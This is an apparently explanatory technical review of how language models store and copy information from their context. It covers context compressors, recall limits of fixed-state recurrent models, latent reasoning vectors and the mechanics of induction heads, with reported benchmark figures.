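He trained the encoder together with the decoder in half of the experiments, and in the other half he took the encoder from an already trained autoencoder and froze it. Each cell shows the accuracy on next-token prediction, then on copying.

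| Training | Encoder trained with decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 43.2%, 43.7% | 42.3%, 42.6% |
| Next token and copying | 42.1%, 86.1% | 40.8%, 82.7% |
| Next token and blank copying | 41.5%, 50.6% (blank) | 40.4%, 52.6% (blank) |

After next-token training alone, the models' accuracy was only about half a percentage point higher on copying than on predicting new text. This was also true with the frozen encoder, whose vectors contained nearly the whole text, so the decoder must have left most of that information unused. The combined objective roughly doubled copying accuracy and lowered next-token accuracy by one or two points, but blank copying remained much harder.

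Training on copying didn't always teach a decoder to use good vectors either. With a frozen autoencoder encoder, Badger's decoder at first learned to copy no better than it did without the encoder. He suspected that it relied on the visible tokens because predicting from them was easier to learn. So he trained the decoder first on blank copying, where the memory vectors were its only source of information, and showed it the tokens later. The decoder then used the vectors, and its copying improved.

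It is less clear whether good copying makes a model more useful. Three special tokens mark the start of a copying task, so a model could learn to use its memory only after those tokens. Badger reports better results on tests that depend on information in the input, and concludes that the model also uses its memory outside copying tasks. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, code completion rose from 13.2 to 16.5 and summarisation from 2.9 to 3.4, while information retrieval stayed at about 0.8. The models were small, and most of their LongBench scores are too close to zero to show much beyond the gain in code completion. Performance on three general language tests fell slightly.

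Adapting an existing model also made it worse at another task. Badger used Llama-3.2-1B as the decoder and trained it to copy from memory vectors. The model's accuracy on the exam questions of MMLU fell from 37.8 to 28.7 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while its accuracy on school science questions hardly changed. The training seems to have damaged the model's stored knowledge more than its general language ability.

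### Compressors for existing language models

Developers of context compressors want to shorten a capable model's input without losing the model's abilities. They measure compression by the number of tokens each memory vector replaces.

Gist tokens, introduced in 2023, compress prompts by changing which positions the model can attend to, as *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) explains. Later tokens can attend to a few gist tokens but not to the prompt itself, so the model has to learn to store the prompt's content in the gist tokens. Kuratov and colleagues cite compression ratios of up to 26 with only a minor loss in performance.

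The in-context autoencoder, from the same period, compresses passages for a frozen language model. Its encoder is a lightly adapted copy of that model, trained on both reconstruction and next-token prediction. The autoencoder's effective compression ratio was only 4. A successor called 500xCompressor reached 480, but with a substantial loss of quality.

Other methods compress the key-value cache. KV-Distill (2025) reports shrinking it by a factor of up to 100 with negligible loss in question answering. Cartridges (2025) distils a whole collection of documents into a cache of fixed size. *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cartridges needs about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors per collection for the cache to work as well as the full text.

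*Context Cascade Compression* (Liu and Qiu, 2025) reports the best recent results on reconstruction. Its encoder has 1.5 billion parameters and its decoder 3 billion. The encoder reads a document followed by a fixed number of trainable query vectors, and its outputs at the query positions become the memory vectors. The decoder then repeats the document from these vectors. After training on a million pages, the model restored documents of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens with a precision of 98.4 per cent from 64 vectors (a compression ratio of 19.7) and 93.3 per cent from 32 vectors (a ratio of 39.4). DeepSeek-OCR, which compresses text by turning it into an image, achieved 59.1 per cent at a ratio of 19.7.

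The ratio alone doesn't determine the precision. With 100 vectors, the precision for these long documents was 97.5 per cent, slightly lower than with 64, so lack of space wasn't limiting precision there. Errors were concentrated towards the end of the text. Liu and Qiu compare this to human forgetting, but earlier mistakes may also contribute, because they are already part of the decoder's input when it writes the end.

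Li and colleagues built the strongest general-purpose compressor among these systems. An encoder with 0.6 billion parameters reads the text in windows of 1,024 tokens. It averages the hidden vectors of every 4, 8 or 16 neighbouring tokens, and a small adapter converts each average into a memory vector for a decoder with 4 billion parameters. Like Badger, they combined next-token prediction with a task in which the model repeats compressed text. They trained the adapter first, then the encoder, and finally everything together. Training everything from the start gave worse results, as did keeping the decoder frozen.

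At a ratio of 16, their system took 0.21 seconds to process 64,000 tokens and be ready to write its first token, while Llama-3.2-1B took 0.81 seconds with the uncompressed text. At that ratio, the system also answered 66 per cent of questions about long medical records correctly, compared with 23 per cent for Llama-3.2-1B. At a ratio of 4, it beat the original 4-billion-parameter model on LongBench. Compression can't add information, so the extra training probably accounts for that gain.

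The 16-fold model also compressed its own reasoning while it solved mathematical problems. It replaced each older stretch of 512 tokens with 32 memory vectors and kept the most recent tokens as text. Accuracy fell from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent.

*LatentPress* (2026) reports that a small trained encoder can preserve or improve accuracy even with a frozen decoder. This seems to conflict with what Li and colleagues found, but the *LatentPress* tests consist of questions about conversations and documents, which may require fewer details than the retrieval tests Li and colleagues included.

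| Method | What it compresses | Tokens per vector, or reduction of the cache | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist tokens | Prompts | Up to 26 | Minor |
| 500xCompressor | Passages | Up to 480 | Substantial |
| KV-Distill | Key-value cache | Up to 100 | Negligible in question answering |
| Liu and Qiu | Documents of up to 1,300 tokens | 19.7 and 39.4 | Precision of 98.4% and 93.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Long inputs and the model's own reasoning | 4, 8 and 16 | Two points in mathematics at 16 |

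### Losses that are hard to notice

Text restored from a compressed form can be fluent but wrong. *When Less is More* (2026) tests 27 compressors with 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters. At a compression ratio of 4, the restored texts had BLEU scores of 90 to 97 out of 100. The scores were 81 to 86 at a ratio of 16, and 17 to 33 at a ratio of 64.

The paper also tests details with two sets of questions. One set covers texts with altered facts, such as a statement that Einstein was born in France. The other covers relations, such as who did what to whom. When the Llama compressor grew from 3 to 90 billion parameters at a compression ratio of 16, its BLEU score rose from 81 to 86, but its accuracy fell from 82 to 65 per cent on the altered facts and from 83 to 60 per cent on the relations. In one restored text, a "blue-banded bee" became a honey bee.

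Models of all sizes had the same training protocol, which may have suited the mid-sized ones best, so it isn't certain that size itself causes these errors. But one would expect such errors when there is too little storage space, because an unusual fact takes many bits to store, and a decoder without those bits produces a more likely version instead.

*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of these methods, points out that it is hard to determine which facts a compressed state has preserved. Li and colleagues therefore gave their model a tool that returns the original text of any compressed chunk. At a compression ratio of 16, this greatly improved the model's accuracy in finding single facts in long texts. The model could tell from the memory vectors where to look, but often couldn't get the exact answer from them.

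### One pass against thousands of steps

Kuratov and colleagues estimate that trained encoders can losslessly compress about 10 tokens into each vector in practice, compared with 1,568 for their own search. Liu and Qiu have since raised the encoder figure to between 20 and 30, with an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent, but this is still about fifty times less than the search achieves. Assuming 3 to 4 bits per token, Liu and Qiu's most compressed documents store less than 0.1 bits per number in the memory vectors, whereas optimised vectors store about 1.2.

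One reason is that the search can correct a vector up to 5,000 times for a single text, while an encoder has to produce the vector in one pass, with no check on whether the decoder can recover the text from it.

An encoder also has to work for texts it has never seen. A search can end at any of the scattered vectors that reproduce a text, but an encoder needs a rule that maps every text to a suitable vector, and training has to find that rule. Badger's failure with random tokens shows that this can be impossible in practice even when the vector has ample capacity.

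But an encoder can also store a substantial amount of information in a vector in a single pass. In one experiment in *Language Mixers IV*, an encoder read a whole 512-token text. A decoder then predicted the same text token by token, using the encoder's vector and the correct earlier tokens. The search by Kuratov and colleagues used the same task, but here a trained encoder supplied the vector. The cross-entropy was about 0.1 nats per token, compared with 2.6 without the vector. Over the whole text, the vector therefore contributed about 1,850 bits, or 1.8 for each of its 1,024 numbers.

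That is denser than the optimised vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, although the models and texts differ too much for an exact comparison. The important difference is probably that Badger trained his decoder together with the encoder, so the two could develop their own code, and the decoder had no other task. Compressing text for an existing language model requires either producing vectors that the model can already decode or retraining the model without damaging its other abilities. The model must also be able to use the content to answer questions, which it could not do with the vectors found by search.

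A search that takes minutes is also too slow for a system that has to respond to a new document immediately. A similar delay is acceptable in Cartridges because users can prepare a cache once and then ask many questions about the same documents.

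## Models that carry only a fixed-size state

A transformer can retrieve information missing from one vector by attending to earlier positions. Recurrent and state-space models have only their fixed-size state. Their computation per token therefore stays constant however long the text gets, but they can't recover anything the state leaves out.

Linear attention is a simple modern example. It drops the softmax from ordinary attention, so each layer can add up its keys and values as it reads instead of storing them separately. The state is a matrix $M$:

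$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = M_t^\top q_t = \sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Suppose a layer has stored the value "Ortega" under the key "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, its query matches that key, and the output $o_t$ contains "Ortega". The query also overlaps slightly with the other keys, so the output includes a little of every other value too. This is the same interference as in superposition, and it grows with each new token.

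Newer designs therefore also remove old content. A forget gate multiplies the old state by a factor below 1, which the layer computes from the current token. The delta rule, used in DeltaNet, erases what the state holds under the current key before writing the new value. Gated DeltaNet uses both methods. Mamba's gates control how much of each token it writes and how quickly older content fades.

### The copying bound

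Suppose a model reads $n$ random tokens and must then repeat them from a state of $S$ bits. By the same counting argument as for memory vectors, it can repeat at most $2^S$ different texts. All $|V|^n$ possible texts are equally likely, which gives

$$P(\text{exact copy}) \le \frac{2^S}{|V|^n}.$$

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this for every model with a fixed-size state. The limit doesn't depend on the model's parameters or computing time, so a larger network with the same state has the same limit. Meyer and colleagues suggest that their counting argument may also cover Mamba, but Mamba's hidden states could grow without bound, which complicates the proof.

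In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained a DeltaNet language model with 340 million parameters. Their figures imply a state of about 130,000 numbers in each layer, or 2.08 million bits at 16 bits per number. A token from the model's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 14.97 bits, so the limit for one layer is about 139,000 tokens. The chance of exactly copying a text two tokens longer than that is at most one in a billion. But the model has more than one layer and its training texts had only 4,096 tokens, so the bound doesn't rule out exact copying at the lengths it was trained for.

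A transformer avoids the bound because its key-value cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies like an induction head, but looks for an earlier occurrence of the last $g$ tokens instead of only the current one. The method can fail only if some sequence of $g$ tokens occurs twice, which has a probability below $n^2/|V|^g$ in a random text of $n$ tokens. For 300 random letters and $g=5$, this probability is less than 1 per cent. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

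### Learning to copy

Jelassi and colleagues also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. A 300-letter string contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits each, so lack of space can't explain why Mamba learned more slowly. In another experiment, they trained the models on strings of at most 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately as the strings grew past 50 letters, while the transformers' accuracy declined more slowly.

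In one lookup task, the model was given a string, then a short sequence from it, and had to produce the tokens that followed that sequence in the string. Mamba and an older recurrent network did badly on strings longer than those in training. When the short sequence came before the string, both succeeded at every length tested. They could then look for the match as they read and store only what came after it, instead of the whole string.

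The gap also appears in ordinary language models. Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba models of similar size, trained on the same data. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general. In one test, the researchers generated a phone book with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777" and asked the models for one person's number. With 70 or more entries in the book, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion.

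The smallest Pythia model also beat the largest Mamba model at copying passages of web text. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba model didn't copy any 300-token passage exactly. They note that the larger Mamba models have enough bits in their states to store such passages, and attribute the gap to an architecture that makes copying harder to learn.

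### How recall grows with the state

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, varied the size of the state. Their models read a list of random pairs, such as "A 4 B 3 C 6", and then had to give the number paired with each letter they were asked about. The test lists had up to 256 pairs. Within each architecture, a larger state almost always improved recall. At the same state size, recall still differed considerably between architectures. Mamba had the best recall for its state size among the existing designs, and convolution-based models did much worse.

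Arora and colleagues also trained language models with about 1.3 billion parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. Their own design, Based, combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy in nats, and lower is better. SWDE and FDA test whether a model can extract details from a document.

| Model | Perplexity | SWDE | FDA | Common-sense questions |
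|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 42.0% | 73.2% | 47.6% |
| Based | 7.43 | 30.8% | 24.4% | 46.7% |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 25.9% | 12.9% | 46.8% |

Two models that differ by 3 per cent in perplexity can thus differ nearly sixfold on FDA. Average scores barely reflect this weakness because few predictions depend on recalling an exact detail.

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured more precisely how recall depends on state size. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, small linear-attention models could recall about one key-value pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Increasing the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million with the same state size made little difference. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each pair needed about 36 numbers.

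Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) explain this pattern in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. They found that small Mamba models store pairs much as linear attention does, compressing keys and values into nearly perpendicular vectors. As with superposition, the worst case needs a state that grows with the square of the number of pairs. But when the model recalls one pair, the errors from the other pairs usually cancel in part, so a state proportional to the number of pairs times the logarithm of the vocabulary size is normally enough. The paper also proves that a state that grows more slowly than this would be too small.

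The earlier rough superposition estimate, $d/(2\ln|V|)$, is fairly close if $d$ is the number of numbers in the state. With 4,096 possible values, it predicts one pair for every 17 numbers, about twice the measured capacity. Each value takes 12 bits to specify, so the models store roughly 0.4 bits per number. Kuratov and colleagues stored about 1.2 bits per number in optimised memory vectors.

The rule also holds for much larger states. Lindqvist and Orvieto predicted that a single layer from their language models could recall 3,600 pairs. After training on the task, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 out of 4,096, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018. In a separate test with 4,096 random tokens to copy, they scored the layers by teacher forcing and stopped all changes to the state while the layers repeated the text:

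| Single layer, same state size | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,988 |

Even the best result is less than 3 per cent of the 139,000 tokens that the bound allows. Kimi Delta Attention has a separate forgetting rate for each channel of the state. In this experiment it did not learn to stop many of those channels from fading, so it stored only about half as much as the other models.

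In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), plain linear attention failed to recall 16 or 24 pairs at any state size tested, while a gated version improved steadily as the state grew. State size predicts recall only once a model has learned to use the state. Whether it learns to do so depends on the rest of its design and on its training.

### When a model forgets too little

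In *Stuffed Mamba*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure Mamba-2's capacity by finding out when it learns to forget. Mamba-2 models trained on texts of 8,000 tokens could usually find a five-digit passkey in texts of that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens they mostly failed, even when the passkey was near the end. A model that had run out of space and dropped the oldest tokens should still have found a recent passkey.

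The problem arose because the state retained old tokens too strongly. In some heads, the first token still had over 99.7 per cent of its original strength after 8,000 tokens. As more tokens arrived, they interfered with one another until even recent ones became unreadable. Making the state fade slightly faster, without retraining, reduced the problem.

Chen and colleagues think the training texts were too short to fill the state, so the models never had to learn to forget. They trained models with different state sizes on texts of different lengths, and the shortest training length at which forgetting appeared grew in proportion to state size. This length is an indirect estimate of capacity because it marks the point where keeping everything starts to hurt prediction. It probably also depends on the kind of text.

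The longest text in which a model could find a five-digit passkey grew exponentially with the size of the state. After further training, a model with 370 million parameters found the passkey almost perfectly in texts of 256,000 tokens. It could do this without storing the whole text, since five digits take only about 17 bits. It needed to recognise the passkey and keep it intact while reading the rest.

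### Writing the right things to the state

Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments with language models show that ordinary training can leave much of a model's capacity unused. They gave the pretrained DeltaNet a passage of 2,048 tokens followed by the same passage again, and measured how well it predicted the second copy under teacher forcing. It got 56 per cent of the tokens right, compared with 95.4 per cent for a similar transformer. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's accuracy was close to the 50 per cent it reached without seeing the first copy.

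After further training on copying, DeltaNet copied 99.8 per cent of the tokens at that length with the same size of state as before. But its accuracy at ordinary prediction on text it hadn't seen fell from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

A gentler method worked better. During the last fifth of ordinary training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences within each text and gave extra weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a long context. On average, accuracy in extracting details from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points, and perplexity rose by 2.0. For rare word pairs that had last occurred far back in the text, the fixed-state models matched a transformer with standard training. This comparison slightly favours the fixed-state models, because transformers benefit from the same changes.

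A second problem is that a model may fail to pick out the information it needs as it reads. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on looking up a person's number in a phone book, with the person named before the book began. The models only had to store one number, yet their accuracy still fell as the book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

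Yarden and colleagues traced the failure to the gates that control how strongly each token changes the state. They recorded the gate values for the ten digits of the right number in the version with the extra word, and used them in the version without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the version with the extra word, and the reverse exchange lowered it by about as much. Increasing these gate values brought accuracy close to 100 per cent, and decreasing them brought it close to zero. The state therefore had room for the number, and the model could read it back once it was stored.

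A Mamba layer sets its gates from the current token's vector alone. This vector clearly showed that an entry was the one requested only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected it several layers later. By then, the text had already passed through many of the layers that matter most for retrieval. But in the lookup task of Jelassi and colleagues, small models had no trouble when the question came first. Those models had trained on exactly that task, while the models in the phone-book test had learned from general text.

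### How much attention is enough

Hybrid models add some ordinary attention to a mostly recurrent network. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained 72 models with different mixtures, up to 1.3 billion parameters, for *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025). General language scores hardly changed with the share of attention. On RULER, a set of recall and long-text tasks, models with only linear (recurrent) layers scored between about 0.1 and 0.35, and a transformer scored about 0.42. Most hybrids reached the transformer's score with one attention layer for every three linear ones, which reduces the key-value cache to a quarter of the transformer's.

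Recall still depended on the type of recurrent layer. RetNet, whose state fades at a fixed rate regardless of the text, had almost no recall even with attention layers added. Gated DeltaNet and HGRN-2, which both use learned gates, did best. Since all the models had a context of only 4,096 tokens, these ratios may not hold for much longer texts.

A model can work with far less attention if its designers know which heads to keep. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) switched off each of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the most important heads, replaced the rest with recurrent ones, and trained the new model to imitate the original.

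| Attention heads kept | Looking up values in a list | Extracting details (SWDE) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 34.0% |
| 512 (original model) | 99.3% | 78.6% | 33.1% |

With ten heads, the hybrid reached 95 per cent of the original's average score on tasks that rely on retrieval. Bick and colleagues then shrank the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss. They conclude that purely recurrent models need large states partly to make up for missing retrieval. But the ten heads came from a transformer that had already learned to retrieve, so the result doesn't show that a new model with only ten attention heads would learn this.

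Theory also suggests that a few attention heads can be enough for recall. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) constructs a hybrid that solves a recall task with one Mamba layer and three attention heads.

In existing hybrids, attention seems to do all of the retrieval. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in two versions of RecurrentGemma and one of Jamba, and retrieval accuracy fell to zero. Keeping 15 per cent of the attention heads preserved almost all of the accuracy. This shows how attention and recurrent layers divide the work in these models, where they were trained together. Recurrent layers trained without attention might have learned to retrieve at least some details.

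### Feeding a hidden vector back into the model

How much a vector can store also matters when a transformer reasons without writing words. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model takes its last hidden vector as the next input instead of the token it would have written. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries at most 15.6 bits, and a vector could carry much more from one step to the next.

This vector has to carry any result that the model computes in its last layers and needs at the start of its next step, because attention in the first layers can't read what later layers computed. The vector doesn't need to carry the question, since attention can still look that up. Each vector takes up its own position in the input, so later steps should be able to attend to earlier ones. The memory is therefore less restricted than a recurrent model's fixed-size state.

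Farhan and Chaudhary (2026), in *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, nevertheless report that Coconut loses 87 per cent of its information by the sixth pass. They used the smallest GPT-2 and compared the hidden vector from the first pass with those from later passes on 100 examples. The average cosine similarity had fallen to 0.126 by the sixth pass, and the 87 per cent figure is 1 minus this number.

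Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors, not how much information they share. If a layer applied the same 90-degree rotation to every vector, the similarity would drop to zero, but anyone who knew the rotation could recover the original exactly. Two nearly identical vectors can also differ in the one detail that matters. The vector should also change from one reasoning step to the next. A better test would be to train a decoder to recover the result of the first step from the sixth vector, and to check whether attention can still retrieve that result from its original position.

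Farhan and Chaudhary also gave the model an extra memory vector, with learned gates for writing, reading and forgetting. The similarity at the sixth pass rose to 0.216, which they describe as retaining 71 per cent more information. Some increase is expected because the gates add earlier content back into the current vector.

The extra memory raised accuracy on actual tasks, from 31.4 to 34.0 per cent on school mathematics, from 10.4 to 14.0 per cent on questions that combine several facts, and from 92 to 96 per cent on a planning task. When the model could write to the memory only during the first two passes, it still scored 13.2 per cent on the questions that combine facts. Early results may therefore be worth keeping, but each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the small gains could be due to chance.

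## How attention heads copy from context

When Bick and colleagues kept only ten of a transformer's attention heads, the resulting hybrid could still look up almost every value in a list. Copying from the context therefore seems to depend on a small part of the network. The best-understood part is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it.

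### The induction circuit step by step

Suppose a story introduces "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr Durs". If the model splits the name into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the current token is "urs" and the next one should be "ley". To copy it, a head has to attend to the earlier "ley". Searching for tokens similar to "urs" would instead lead to the earlier "urs", one position too early.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers solve this problem. The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends mainly to the position just before and copies that token into the current hidden vector. The vector at the first "ley" then encodes both "ley" and its predecessor, "urs". Let $e(t)$ be the embedding of token $t$, and let the matrix $P$ describe how the previous-token head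 transforms what it copies. The vector at position $j$ is then roughly

$$x_j \approx e(t_j) + e(t_{j-1})\,P.$$

The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with the predecessor recorded at each earlier position. Its query comes from the current token and its keys come from the predecessors. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys, the attention score before scaling is

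$$q_i\cdot k_j \approx e(t_i)\,W_Q W_K^\top P^\top e(t_{j-1})^\top.$$

In a working induction head, this score is large when $t_i$ and $t_{j-1}$ are the same token and small otherwise. At the second "urs", the first "ley" gets the highest score because it is the only token that directly follows an "urs".

Queries and keys only determine where the head attends. What it copies depends on the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which produce the value and the output. The head changes the score of a candidate token $u$ by about

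$$\Delta s_u \approx \sum_{j} a_{ij}\; e(t_j)\,W_V W_O\cdot w_u,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $w_u$ is the row of the output matrix for $u$. Nearly all the weight is on the first "ley", so the head mostly raises the score of "ley". Nothing in these formulas depends on the particular tokens. The circuit can therefore repeat a name that never occurred in the training data.

A single layer can't do this, because its keys depend only on the token at each position. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head mix the key at every position with the key before it:

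$$k_j' = \sigma\,k_j + (1-\sigma)\,k_{j-1},$$

where the model learns the share $\sigma$ during training. Ordinary one-layer models gained little from a longer context, but one-layer models with mixed keys gained much more. GPT-2 seems to contain another version of the circuit, which works with positions. An earlier head attends from the second "urs" to the first and copies its position. The later head shifts this position by one and attends there.

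The circuit needs very little storage at any one position. Each hidden vector only has to identify its own token and the one before it, which takes at most 34 of the 65,536 bits in a Llama-3.1-8B vector. A model can therefore copy a 1,000-token passage exactly even if no vector stores more than two of the tokens.

Matching a single token is ambiguous if that token has occurred several times, so many induction heads compare several recent tokens at once. Copying also leads to errors when a text departs from its earlier pattern. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Models gave this "Potter" a lower probability after induction heads formed, early in training, than they had before.

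### Finding induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random text. They generate 25 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and give each head two scores. The prefix-matching score is the average share of the head's attention on tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the head's output favours the attended token over all others. Random tokens are important because in ordinary text a head could score well by attending to words that would fit next.

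They examined 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. Besides finding the heads, they wanted to know how much of a model's use of context depends on them. They measured this use of context as the difference in cross-entropy between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with more than one layer, cross-entropy was about 0.4 nats (0.6 bits) lower at the 500th token, almost regardless of the model's size.

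The table gives their own rating of the evidence. "Causal" evidence comes from switching heads off.

| Models | Induction heads contribute to this gain | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

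In the small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the gain from context. In models with feed-forward layers, switching off a head also disturbs the neurons that use its output, so the size of the effect is harder to interpret. Olsson and colleagues didn't switch off heads in the large models. Their main evidence there is that induction heads and the gain from context appear at the same time in training, but they acknowledge that something else may develop then too.

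Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the circuit more directly in two-layer models. In a comment published with the paper, he reports replacing each head's attention with a simple rule and measuring how much of the head's contribution remained. Always attending to the previous token preserved 99 per cent of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, exact matching of one token preserved about 65 per cent, and matching two tokens as well added another 10 percentage points. The remaining quarter must come from something less exact, which may include matches between similar tokens, since Scherlis found that the head's output also promotes words related to the one it copies.

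Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also match text by meaning. One attends from a German sentence to the next word in its English and French versions. Another was tested on lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also score highly for prefix matching on random tokens, at 0.85 and 0.94. These examples were hand-picked, so they don't indicate how common such heads are.

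### Copying tokens and copying meanings

A head that copies one token at a time isn't well suited to translation, because a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models also have heads that copy whole words. They call these "concept induction heads" and use "token induction heads" for those that copy one token at a time.

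They searched for the heads with words such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The model read a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", and then the same random string again, so the next token should be "w" and the one after it "ax". They recorded each head's output just before "w" and inserted it at the same point of another prompt, in which they had replaced the first copy of the string and the word. This second prompt gave the model no "waxwing" to copy. If the insertion nevertheless made "ax" more likely one step later, the head had probably carried the whole word and not only its first token. A head's concept score is the average increase over 1,024 names and terms:

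$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1024}\sum_{c}\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{with insertion}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{without})\big],$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the word. For the token score, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the very next token.

In all four models tested, each with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, few heads ranked near the top on both scores. Token heads and concept heads also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7B is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". The model has read the whole word by its last token, so the vector there can represent all of it. Copying by meaning therefore relies on a vector that summarises earlier tokens, but it only has to summarise the few tokens of one word.

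Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind, replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. The model had to continue a second list of ten words that repeated, translated or otherwise changed the first. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
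| Repeat English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Repeat words in capitals | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Much worse |

Either kind of head is enough to repeat English words, but only token heads can repeat a random string, which has no meaning to copy. However, this separation was weaker for single-token words, and disabling token heads in Pythia-6.9B gave less clear results.

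Disabling 32 token heads, out of 1,024 heads in total, made Llama-2-7B paraphrase sentences that it should have repeated. It changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", dropped a phrase and moved others around. Under the same treatment, Llama-3-8B rewrote a four-line Python loop as one line that does the same thing. Such paraphrases would score low on Badger's test, which counts only tokens in the right place.

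The concept heads seem to carry meanings independently of language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 of these heads while Llama-2-7B was translating the word for "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". Other heads, called function vector heads, carry the task. When the researchers exchanged the outputs of these heads between two translation prompts, the model translated the same word, but into a different language.

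Feucht and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who argue that function vector heads are mainly responsible when a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. This argument bears on the claim that induction heads explain most of a model's use of context. It doesn't contradict the results on repeated text, but it is a reason to doubt that one kind of head accounts for everything a large model does with its context.

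### Recall of noun lists

Even without looking at individual heads, one can test how well a model remembers exact words. Armeni, Honey and Linzen (2022), in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models*, used short stories in which Mary writes down a list of nouns, such as "county, muscle, vapor", takes a break, and reads the list again. They calculated the surprisal of each noun, $-\log_2 p$, and compared the averages for the two lists:

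$$\text{repeat surprisal} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean surprisal in the second list}}{\text{mean surprisal in the first list}}.$$

The researchers tested the smallest GPT-2 and a transformer of the same design that they had trained on Wikipedia articles. The table shows the median scores for lists of ten unrelated nouns, excluding the first noun of each list. A score near 0 means the model predicts the second list almost perfectly, and a score near 100 means the first list was no help.

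| Second list | GPT-2 | Transformer trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Same nouns in the same order | 2% | 88% |
| Same nouns in a new order | 58% | 92% |
| Different nouns | 96% | 99% |

GPT-2 recalled both the nouns and their order, and it relied on the order so much that its predictions got worse when the order changed. A model that remembered all ten nouns but treated every order as equally likely would need only about 2 bits per noun on average. If a noun took 12 bits in the first list, that would be a score of 17 per cent. GPT-2's score on the reordered list was much higher, at 58 per cent, presumably because it gave most of the probability to the noun that had come next in the original list, as an induction head would.

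The score hardly changed when Armeni and colleagues varied the list from three to ten nouns, or the text between the lists from 26 to 435 tokens. We would expect this of a lookup, whereas a summary should get worse as it covers more.

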